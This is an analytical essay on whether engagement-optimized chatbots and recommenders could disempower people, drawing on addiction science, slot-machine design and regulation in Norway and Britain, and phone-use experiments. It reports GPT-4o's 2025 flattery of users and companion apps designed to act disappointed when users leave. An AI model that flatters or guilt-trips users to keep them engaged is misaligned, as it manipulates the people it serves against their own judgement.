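# Could AI Disempower People by Being Hard to Stop Using?

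## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Recommender systems, the software that predicts how a user will respond to items and chooses which to show, have helped decide what people see online since the 1990s. Chatbots now do so too. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companion apps are chatbot products for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, and some have tens of millions of users. The companies behind all these products can see how long each person stays and how often they come back, and can adjust the product until those numbers rise.

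Some researchers worry that AI systems tuned to hold attention could leave people less able to run their own lives, and that if this happened to enough people, a whole society could lose some of its ability to govern itself. This outcome would be disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to direct their own lives or their shared institutions. It would happen without open conflict between humans and machines.

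Most accounts of humans losing control to AI differ from this one. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The abilities they list for such a system include deceiving people, evading monitors and copying itself to new machines. The system would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully and a setting that allowed it to. A product that people find hard to stop using needs none of these things. It can do exactly what its developer asked and pass every test for sabotage.

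Bengio and colleagues distinguish a "passive" loss of control, in which AI is widely adopted and over-reliance on it undermines human control. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a similar category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and become disempowered or mentally weakened. Both are close to the claim, but neither requires that people use AI more than they want to, since they may hand over decisions because AI makes them well or cheaply.

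*We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* (Mahari and Pataranutaporn, 2024) argues that "AI concerns overemphasize harms arising from subversion rather than seduction." Subversion means AI systems escaping human control or understanding, and seduction means people willingly entering relationships with AI that they then find hard to leave. Mahari and Pataranutaporn predict that generative AI will be more seductive than earlier media because a chatbot can produce endless material fitted to one person, while TikTok can only serve what humans have made. They cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs in which sexual role-play was the second most popular use, which shows demand but doesn't measure harm.

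They also raise the most awkward objection to their view, which they trace to the work of the psychologist Sherry Turkle: who are we to say that what you like is not what you deserve? Liberal societies don't outlaw adultery, and they mostly leave adults to love whom or what they please. If people just like chatbots a great deal, there may be nothing to fix. The claim survives this objection only if it rests on the user's own judgement rather than someone else's idea of a good life.

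### Five links, each of which can fail

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. A company optimizes a system for engagement.
2. The optimization finds behaviour that raises engagement.
3. Some users then use the system against their own judgement.
4. Those users lose agency in other parts of their lives.
5. The loss reaches enough people, for long enough, that society steers itself less well.

Each of these could turn out otherwise. A company might train for accuracy instead. Optimization might raise usage only by making the product work better, in which case the rising numbers are good news. Heavy users may be glad of the time they spent. Someone may regret an hour of scrolling every night and still hold down a job, raise children and vote. And a product can wreck many lives while courts, parliaments and schools work about as well as before.

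A chain like this is much less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. The 80% is only for illustration, since nobody has good numbers for these links. The early links still matter on their own, because a product that traps a minority of its users does harm even if society at large never notices.

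Scale is also hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million users, that is roughly a million people, which may be enough to count as a social problem, but about one user in 670 seems too small a share to suggest that society is losing control. Attachment also doesn't establish that anyone is using ChatGPT against their own judgement.

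Much of the writing on this subject gives the least support to the step from individuals to society. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes a displacement of agency that "is not felt as coercion", because it builds up from interactions that people freely choose and find satisfying. It adds that when this happens to millions of people, society's collective capacity to think, connect and cope also shrinks. That may be right, but the argument mostly infers a weakened society from many weakened individuals. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that disempowerment could be gradual, say more about how institutions themselves might stop answering to people.

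Slot machines, phones, feeds and chatbots provide evidence about different links, and each case counts only for the links it tests. For example, an experiment in which a new ranking formula raises time spent supports link 2 but doesn't test link 4.

### Engagement, and behaviour that nobody ordered

Engagement is observable use of a product: time spent, messages sent, clicks, return visits. Engagement optimization means choosing or training a system's behaviour so that measured engagement rises. Companies like engagement because they can log it cheaply for every user within seconds. But it is a poor measure of what people value, because the log records use whatever the reason for it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that most recommendation engines work by predicting engagement, and that a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch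 addictive videos out of temptation.

Behaviour that raises engagement can get into a product in two ways. The first is that a designer puts it there deliberately. Mahari and Pataranutaporn point to "dark patterns", deliberate design choices that maximize engagement, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites research on companion apps designed to make the AI act disappointed when a user leaves.

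In other cases, optimization produces the behaviour without anyone intending it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users. OpenAI had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The training process explains how this can happen. Developers start from a base model that has learned to continue text. OpenAI, in its May 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, describes two further stages. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and reward signals push it toward answers that score well. People can't grade millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly get much of the score from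 a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people will rate highly or keep engaging with.

In the standard recipe, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and training adjusts those numbers until the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B comes out close to

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

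A one-point lead then means people would pick A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

A chatbot's behavior depends heavily on what the human data recorded. If the data show which answers kept people talking, the chatbot learns to optimize engagement. If they show which answers earned a thumbs-up, it learns to optimize approval, which is related but different, since a person can approve of an answer and then close the app. So a chatbot trained on ratings supports link 1 only loosely. Training and use also differ in timescale. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on using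 them over long periods.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model finds unintended shortcuts that score well without fulfilling the intended goal. Flattery is an example when the objective is helpfulness, but compulsive use arguably isn't one when the objective is engagement, because more use is the objective.

A behaviour that began by accident can also become a design choice if the company notices that it increases return visits and keeps it. Designed and accidental behaviours need different remedies. A developer can quickly delete a scripted guilt trip, but has to change what training rewards to remove a tendency spread across a model's weights.

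### Compulsive use, and three things that look like it

Compulsive use is use that continues against the person's own considered judgement about how much to use. An example is someone who decides at eleven to put the phone away, is still scrolling at one, and has already deleted the app twice this month. This definition is less strict than the clinical criteria for addiction, and it sets no minimum number of hours. Three other kinds of heavy use can produce an identical usage log.

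Strong preference is the simplest of these terms. A retired man plays online chess for four hours a day as a hobby. If his daughter asks whether he would like to play less, he truthfully says no.

Habit is use that happens without attention. The psychologists Robinson and Berridge, whose theory of addiction comes up below, retell a story about a man who told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke. The visitor pointed out that the man was already smoking. Finishing food had automatically prompted him to light up. Many people unlock their phones in the same way while waiting for a lift. A mere habit stops once the person notices it, so habit alone doesn't explain the scroller at one in the morning, who knows he is scrolling and continues.

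Useful reliance is the hardest to keep separate, because it can also have drawbacks. A driver who always follows satellite navigation may become worse at reading maps and still think the convenience is worth it. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, or passing mental work to an outside tool. It saves effort but can weaken skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If that result holds up, it shows that people can lose competence without any compulsion to use the tool. Such findings matter for human autonomy, but they can't confirm the chain, because they show something like link 4 happening without link 3.

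Link 4 threatens agency, a person's ability to decide by their own considered judgement and to act on the decision. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They divide autonomy, or self-rule, into authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own) and agency (being able to enact one's choices), and say that both depend on competence. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes a user's control over the recommender from agency over the rest of the user's life. Compulsive use is a failure of control over the recommender. We need separate evidence to tell whether it also reduces the user's agency over work, friendships or money.

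The same paper warns that how much control users feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. Placebo settings that change nothing may leave users more satisfied, and users may fail to notice large effects from settings that work. So asking people whether they feel in control is not enough to establish whether they are.

Any test that relies on the user's judgement has a deeper problem, which is that the product may change that judgement. A person who has spent a year with a flattering companion may sincerely say that they want nothing else, and by the definition above, that isn't compulsive use. Mahari and Pataranutaporn doubt that people can meaningfully consent to such a relationship, especially when the alternative for many is no company. But if critics can overrule what users say on reflection, Turkle's question applies again in full. Limiting the claim to compulsive use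 makes it easier to defend but leaves out some of what worries people.

### Wanting and liking

Research on drugs suggests that people can overuse something because they want it too much, rather than because they enjoy it too much. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review a theory they first proposed in 1993. Their theory separates wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure the experience gives. The two usually rise and fall together.

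The older account of addiction, that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal, left a good deal unexplained. People become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. People also relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is over.

The theory grew out of experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Researchers use these reactions as a rough gauge of pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still showed normal signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. This was a surprise, because most scientists in the 1980s thought that dopamine produced pleasure. When experimenters stimulated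 the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no extra pleasure in it.

According to this argument, repeated and intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system in vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to cues associated with it. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after they stop using the drug. Since dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, they want the drug more while their pleasure from it stays level or fades.

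In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, and often insisted that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. This fits the theory, which requires only that wanting outgrow enjoyment, not that enjoyment disappear, as is commonly assumed.

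Robinson and Berridge also disagree with theorists who hold that addicted people are simply choosing. They concede that addicted people are not physically forced to take drugs, and that they sometimes resist and respond to incentives. But they argue that a "motivational compulsion" distorts choice itself, so a person may resist many times and still give in. Even a small chance of giving in to each cue adds up. Someone who meets 50 cues a day, as a phone user easily can, and resists 98 out of every 100 will get through only about one day in three without a lapse.

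It is uncertain how far this theory applies to apps. Robinson and Berridge developed it to explain drug addiction, and they are reviewing their own work, which competes with theories that emphasise withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control. They now extend it to some behavioural addictions, citing brain-imaging studies of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters. Their best evidence that people can develop this kind of wanting for ordinary activities comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. But a medicine set off those urges, not the design of a website.

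Even with drugs, most people don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge put the rate at 25–40% among people who try heroin and under 4% among patients prescribed opioids for pain. The theory therefore makes link 3 plausible for some users of some products. With a feed or a chatbot, the sign to look for is that use, or the urge to use, holds steady or grows while enjoyment doesn't keep up. Among commercial products, the theory may fit gambling most closely, since rats are drawn more strongly to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is.

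## Slot machines: how they keep people playing, and what limits changed

Psychologists have studied slot machines since the 1950s, and several governments have banned, slowed or redesigned them. Slot machines therefore offer evidence on how a product keeps people using it and what happens when governments intervene.

A slot machine player stakes credits and presses a button, the reels (now usually drawn on a screen) spin and stop, and certain combinations of symbols pay out. In about two decades, gambling machines went from a minor part of the casino business to the source of 85% of casino profits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. The review is an anonymous reader's account of *Addiction by Design* (2012), in which the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reported on her fieldwork in Las Vegas.

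### A reward could come on any spin

In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner studied how the rule for handing out rewards affects behaviour. They called this rule a schedule of reinforcement. A pigeon that gets food for every tenth peck tends to pause after eating. On a variable-ratio schedule, where the required number of pecks varies unpredictably around ten, the pigeon pecks fast and hardly pauses.

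A slot machine uses a close relative, the random-ratio schedule, in which every spin has the same chance of paying out, whatever happened before. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that software cycles through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly 1,000 a second, and the number it has reached when the player bets determines where the reels stop. If the chance of a payout is p, the average wait is 1/p spins, and the chance of going n spins without a payout is (1 − p)^n. A long losing streak doesn't mean that a win is due, although many gamblers think so.

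Random rewards also make it hard to notice when the rewards have ended. Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons by giving them food for one peck in five on average, then stopped the food without any signal. Over five more sessions, the birds pecked about 570 to 780 times on average, depending on the condition. The experiment had no comparison group with predictable rewards, so it doesn't show how much of this persistence came from the randomness.

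Random payouts can't be the whole explanation, because lotteries also pay out at random and few people ruin themselves on lottery tickets. One obvious difference is speed. Players of modern machines spin about once every three to six seconds. Replacing levers and mechanical reels with buttons and video reels made games three to four times faster, and the manufacturer Bally aims for 3.5 seconds a game, according to Schüll's reviewer.

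Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, compared products using the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire on which a score of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling. People who played slot machines were 3.7 times as likely to score that high as the average gambler, while people who played National Lottery draws were 0.9 times as likely. This doesn't prove that the speed of slot machines causes problem gambling, because people who already have a gambling problem may seek out fast games, and many of them play several products.

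### Losses that sound like wins

On the old three-reel machine, a player bet on one line of symbols and either won or lost. A modern machine accepts bets on many lines at once, some of which zigzag across the screen, so a player can win on one line and still get back less than the total bet. This rarely happens on a one-line game.

Suppose a player bets one 5-cent credit on each of 20 lines, so the spin costs $1. One line wins and pays 5 credits, or 25 cents. The machine outlines the matching symbols, counts up the credits and plays a chime, even though the player has lost 75 cents on the spin. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

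The expected loss over an hour is

spins per hour × stake per spin × (1 − return rate),

where the return rate is the share of all stakes that the machine pays back in the long run. At one spin every five seconds, a $1 stake and a 90% return rate, that comes to 720 × $1 × 0.10, or $72 an hour. At Bally's 3.5 seconds it would be about $103. A 90% return rate sounds generous, but it applies to every spin, so a player who keeps feeding winnings back in will eventually lose everything.

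The number of lines doesn't appear in the formula, so if every line pays back the same share on average, a dollar on one line and a dollar spread over 20 lines cost the same in the long run. But they feel very different to play. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) showed how different by analysing all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, using design documents obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

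| Lines bet on | Real wins | Disguised losses | No payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone playing one line has a 35% chance of going 20 spins in a row without a payout, compared with about 1 in 2,700 for someone playing all 15. With 15 lines, the machine pays something on nearly a third of spins, but more than half of those payouts are smaller than the bet. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* notes that players tend to choose the maximum number of lines, so most of them play this version of the game.

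Dixon and colleagues tested whether people react to disguised losses as they do to wins. They recruited 46 students who had not played casino slots in the past year, because regular gamblers might already have learned to respond to the sounds. The students played a real Lobstermania machine for two 15-minute sessions, betting $3.75 a spin from $200 the researchers supplied, while electrodes recorded their heartbeat and skin conductance. Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a standard measure of arousal.

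Among the 40 students with usable recordings, arousal after disguised losses did not differ significantly from arousal after wins, and both were higher than after ordinary losses. This doesn't show that the students couldn't tell disguised losses from wins. Their hearts slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss, perhaps because real wins came with more sounds and flashing symbols. The students were also playing with someone else's money, which the researchers acknowledge as an unavoidable weakness.

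Later experiments measured players' beliefs and behaviour more directly. In one described in *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013), players won 28 times on average, but they remembered winning 33 times with the sound off and 36 times with it on. So the multi-line game misled them even in silence, and the sound made it somewhat worse. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (2020), Scarfe, Stange and Dixon had a simulated machine play a negative sound after disguised losses. Players then treated these outcomes more like losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin. A regulator could require this change without altering the odds.

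Designers knew that rewards could hide players' losses. Nathan Leland of the manufacturer Silicon Gaming told Schüll in an interview that "positive reinforcement hides loss" (quoted by Dixon and colleagues).

### Do near misses keep people playing?

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Designers of digital slot machines can decide how often near misses happen. The software can make some symbols much more likely than others, so the odds of a three-symbol jackpot can be worse than 1 in 20 million even if each reel appears to have 22 equally likely symbols, which would make the odds 1 in 10,648. According to Schüll's reviewer, designers also make the losing symbols next to a winning one more likely to come up, so that the winning symbol often stops just above or below the line.

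In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) tested the effect with a simplified two-reel game. On each spin, either the player or the computer selected a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same picture. The right reel stopped on the matching picture on one spin in six, one position away on two in six, and further away on the other three.

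Forty volunteers rated each result. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near misses pleased them less than clear misses but made them want to continue more, a small laboratory case in which wanting rose while liking fell. When the computer chose, near misses did not increase the desire to play. The odds were the same either way, so people were probably under an illusion of control and took the near miss as a sign that they were getting better at the game. In basketball, a shot that hits the rim is better than one that misses the backboard, but a near miss on a slot machine is not evidence of skill.

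Brain scans of a second group of 15 people showed that near misses activated some of the same reward-related areas as wins. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, reports that near misses also produced large skin-conductance responses in 10 of 11 studies.

None of this shows that near misses make anyone play longer. Clark and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to continue but didn't let them decide when to stop. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed the experiments that did measure persistence and found most of them weak.

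The best-known study of near misses, by Kassinove and Schare, gave players near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins and then removed all wins. The 30% group kept playing longest, averaging about 10 spins compared with 6 and 7 in the other groups. But the results varied so widely within each group that a few unusually persistent players could have produced the difference. A later team that tried to reproduce this and another early result found an effect in only one of three experiments. In a third study, by Côté and colleagues, every win in the first phase followed a near miss. A near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, so players had good reason to carry on, whereas near misses on real machines don't predict wins.

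Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. They let pigeons and students play for rewards, stopped the rewards, and replaced the wins with either near misses or "far misses", which had just as many winning symbols but in a less promising order. Neither of two experiments with eight pigeons each found a significant difference between the two kinds of miss. Nor did an experiment with 296 students, of whom 178 played long enough to count.

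They also questioned their own method. In a final experiment, a signal that pigeons had clearly learned to associate with food failed to keep them pecking once the food stopped, so the test may be too insensitive to detect an effect of near misses. The evidence therefore supports an effect of near misses on arousal and on the stated desire to play, but the effect on actual play remains unproven. Some papers, including *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, nonetheless treat the effect on actual play as settled.

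The same gap will come up again with apps. A feature can excite people, and they can say it makes them want more, even if it doesn't increase the time they spend.

### The zone, and the player card

The heavy gamblers Schüll met in her fieldwork mostly played to get into what they called "the zone", rather than to beat the odds. In this state they were so absorbed in the rhythm of the game that they stopped noticing time, money and other people. Many disliked winning because it interrupted them. Some jammed objects into the buttons so that the machine would play by itself.

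Schüll compares the zone to flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task. A chess player's flow ends with the game and a surgeon's with the operation, but machine gambling has no natural end except running out of money. One woman, Sharon, spent four days in a casino trying to lose everything she had. When she got home to sleep, she found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too.

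The fieldwork alone doesn't settle whether this is compulsive use. Some of these gamblers saved carefully so that they could play, and many said that the machine was the one place where they felt in control, which could reflect a strong preference for oblivion. What gamblers do to stop themselves is better evidence. Fekjaer (2022), a Norwegian clinician, describes a sharp contrast between his patients' attitudes and their actions, and says that some feel they need extreme strategies to quit. *Facing up to Problem Gambling* describes Australia's long-running self-exclusion schemes, in which gamblers ask venues to refuse them entry. Such requests suggest that these gamblers are unhappy with their gambling and struggle to stop on their own.

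Casinos also replaced coins with cards. A card is quicker, feels less like spending real money, and lets the casino track each customer's play through a whole session. Some casinos have used the data to spot people in trouble and send them a counsellor, and some let customers set their own spending limits. A game designer in Schüll's book calls such measures "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear". They leave the machine unchanged, which fits the position of the industry's trade body, the American Gaming Association, which has said that the problem lies within individuals and not in the products.

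### How much of the money comes from problem gamblers

A company can prevent harm to players cheaply if most of them enjoy themselves and a few get hurt by accident, but doing so is expensive if the players who get hurt provide much of the revenue.

Estimates of the share of gambling revenue that comes from problem gamblers vary a lot. Stop Predatory Gambling's *The demographic sources of Ontario gambling revenue* reports that a study for the Ontario Problem Gambling Research Centre attributed 60% of the province's gambling-machine revenue to problem gamblers, and 35% of all its gambling revenue to people with moderate or severe problems. Stop Predatory Gambling is a campaign group, but the researcher Kevin Harrigan also presented the figure to a New Hampshire commission (Harrigan, 2010). In Britain, a speaker told Parliament that a House of Lords committee had found that 60% of the industry's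 profits come from the 5% of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

A Finnish study found that spending was much less concentrated among problem gamblers. They were 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of spending, according to the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*. Their share of spending was still almost seven times their share of the sample.

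These figures measure different things. Ontario's 60% covers machines only, the British figure is about profits and includes people who are only at risk, and the Finnish one covers all gambling. Ontario's is the most direct estimate for slot machines, but it is at least 16 years old and comes from one province. Problem gamblers probably provide several times as much gambling revenue as their numbers would predict everywhere researchers have looked, and possibly most of the revenue from machines.

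The Finnish study also found that only 29% of the highest spenders were problem gamblers, so even in gambling, most of the heaviest users did not meet the test for a problem. A company or regulator that flagged only the top spenders would be wrong about most of them and miss more than half of the problem gamblers, who spend less.

### Norway removes the machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations, run by more than 100 private operators. Fekjaer writes that it was hard to buy a loaf of bread without passing one, and that a player could lose the equivalent of more than $60 a minute. By 2005 slot machines brought in 45% of the country's gambling revenue.

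The Norwegian government decided to give a state-owned company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on slot machines. Private operators sued, and the case went through all three levels of the courts. In July 2006, before the final ruling, Norway banned the machines from accepting banknotes, so players had to use coins. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* reports that turnover from the machines fell by 40%. The government won its case, and all the machines were removed at the end of June 2007.

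From 2009, Norway's Norsk Tipping brought in replacement machines, about a fifth as many as before. People could play them only with a personal card. Las Vegas casinos used such cards to track their customers, but Norway's card enforced a maximum loss and let players set lower limits or block themselves from playing.

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined 14 years of telephone surveys covering about 28,000 people. The figures below are its model's estimates of the share of Norwegians who took part at least once in the past year.

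| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino-style games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Some Norwegians did gamble elsewhere after the ban, as opponents of bans often say people will. But participation in slot machines fell by about 17 percentage points, while participation in the three alternatives in the table rose by a total of about 2 points in the years after the ban. Participation in online games jumped later, after Norsk Tipping launched its own in 2014 with compulsory loss limits.

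Measures of harm also improved. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell nearly 70%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while total gambling revenue fell by a third. The share of adults with at least a moderate gambling risk fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2008 and 3.0% in 2013. By 2019 it had risen to 4.5%, which researchers linked partly to mobile phones and riskier online games.

The study had no comparable country as a control, and the surveys that measured problem gambling used different methods. Response rates for the participation surveys were also low, at 10% in June 2010 and 4% in an identical survey in June 2020, counting people the callers never reached. The Norwegian gambling regulator is one of the institutions behind the study. Gambling was already falling in Sweden and Denmark, too, though more gradually in Sweden. But a general trend is unlikely to explain why nearly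 all slot machine players disappeared in the same two years as the machines.

Averages also don't show that the ban failed to help some people. A follow-up study by the research institute SINTEF found that about half of frequent slot players benefited, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* cites a study of gamblers in treatment that found a move from slot machines towards sports betting and online gambling.

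When South Dakota shut down its gambling machines for three months, requests for treatment fell quickly, then rose again when the machines came back, which makes coincidence less likely. South Australia only reduced the number of machines per venue, and *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that gambling revenue went up. Players there could still find a free machine. The same review reports that when Norway banned banknotes in slot machines, the share of teenagers gambling at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share gambling at least 20 times. The ban made each machine slower to feed, which apparently had the most effect on the people who used the machines most.

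Norway's experience is also relevant to the last step in the chain, whether harm to individuals can leave a society unable to steer itself. Fekjaer says the government proposed less aggressive machines in 1999, so it took eight years and a long court battle to get rid of the old ones. The industry delayed the decision but could not prevent it.

### Britain slows the game

Britain left online slots available but changed the games. From October 2021, the Gambling Commission required at least 2.5 seconds between spins and banned automatic play. It also banned games from celebrating a payout no larger than the stake, so they could no longer present losses as wins.

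The effects were small. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before the changes with the six months after at a sample of companies. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, and the share of accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. But the monthly number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million, so the number of sessions lasting over an hour rose by about 6%.

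In 2025 Britain also limited the stake on online slots, to £5 a spin for all adults from 9 April and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. The UK government argued in its *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* that this would cap how much anyone could lose in a given time. The cap is high, since a player making one £5 spin every 2.5 seconds can still stake £7,200 an hour, with an expected loss of £360 at a 95% return rate.

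The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the limits:

- Spins per session fell from 136 to 124, and the average loss per session from £4.01 to £3.82.
- Sessions over an hour fell by 12%, to 8.9 million.
- The total number of sessions rose by 18%, to 202 million.
- Slot revenue, which is what players lost, rose by 12%, to £773 million.

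Total losses grew faster than the number of active slot accounts, which rose by 6%, so the average loss per account went up by about 6% before inflation. The limits look like a success when judged by individual sessions, but players had more sessions as well as shorter ones. Some companies also changed how they measure session length during the year, which makes the session figures less reliable than the financial ones.

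This doesn't prove the limits failed, because online slots were growing anyway and losses might have risen faster without the limits. The limits may also have protected a few people from catastrophic losses that don't show up in averages. But they couldn't have changed much for most players, since only 3.3% of online slot stakes were above £2 even in 2021–22.

There is no visible change in harm so far either. *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (Bryce, 2026) reports that the share of British adults scoring as problem gamblers stayed stable from 2023 to 2025. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) puts their number at between 1.0 and 1.5 million. The Gambling Commission has ordered a formal evaluation of the stake limits, with first findings due by the end of 2026.

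*UKGC Study* (2026) examined British bank payments and found that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites also used licensed ones, so most hadn't left the legal market. The finding can't show whether the new limits led any of them to use illegal sites.

Britain plans to go further with physical machines. From June 2027, new ones must have time and loss limits and a running display of what the player has won or lost (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). They also can't have "slam-stop" buttons, which let players halt the reels themselves and so encourage the illusion of control that Clark and colleagues found. Existing machines are exempt.

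### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Slot machines are fairly good evidence for the early links of the chain. Companies chose features that kept people playing, and some players continued against their own judgement, which hurt their savings and their families. The same could happen with an AI product if its developer rewarded it for engagement.

A slot machine can't learn that one player tends to leave after a long losing streak and another after a big win, and adjust to each of them. Casinos can track customers and designers can improve the next machine, but the game itself gives every player the same odds and sounds. A chatbot responds to what each person has just told it, and it may remember what that person said last month. It could find different ways to keep each person using it, including some that no designer thought of.

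This also makes a chatbot harder to inspect. Dixon and colleagues could go through every possible outcome of Lobstermania and count the disguised losses, because a disguised loss is defined exactly, as a payout smaller than the bet. Nobody can list everything a chatbot might say, and no equally simple test identifies a reply that keeps someone talking against their own interests.

Gambling losses are also easier to limit because they are measured in money. They appear on a bank statement, and Norway could set a maximum loss on a gambler's card. Time spent with an AI isn't necessarily a loss, because three hours might go on a tax return, a university application or a conversation the user later regrets. A cap on hours, like the one China places on children's video games, would treat all of these alike.

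Banning chatbots would also take away a tool that many people rely on for work, which removing slot machines in Norway did not. The closer model is therefore what Norway did from 2009, when it allowed machines but put a binding limit on each person's losses. The British figures are a reason to set any such limit per person rather than per session. If an app ended every conversation after half an hour, the company could report shorter sessions while users simply opened more of them.

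## Phone experiments: how much use people would rather avoid

A gambler who asks a casino to turn them away expects to want to gamble later and would rather be stopped. Phone users rarely take a step like that, so it's harder to tell whether someone who spends two and a half hours a day on social media is enjoying it or failing to stop.

Economists look for similar evidence by comparing what people choose in advance with what they later do. Someone who is happy with how much they use an app has no reason to give up money for a tool that locks them out of it. And if a researcher pays them to use it less for a few weeks, they should return to their old level when the payments stop, unless their past use was part of why they kept using it.

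### Two offers to 2,000 phone users

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested both ideas on American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use, and 1,938 people completed the study. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded what was on their screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The researchers call all of this social media use, although web browsing includes other things.

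At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Almost everyone else said they used them too much and, on average, wanted to cut their use by 34%. But people can tell a survey they would like to change without giving anything up, so the researchers also made two offers, each to a randomly chosen group.

The first was a bonus, which offered a quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, up to $150. That is $2.50 for each hour avoided. The bonus group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction, so people valued a large part of their use at less than $2.50 an hour. After the payments ended, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less during the bonus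 period made people want them less afterwards.

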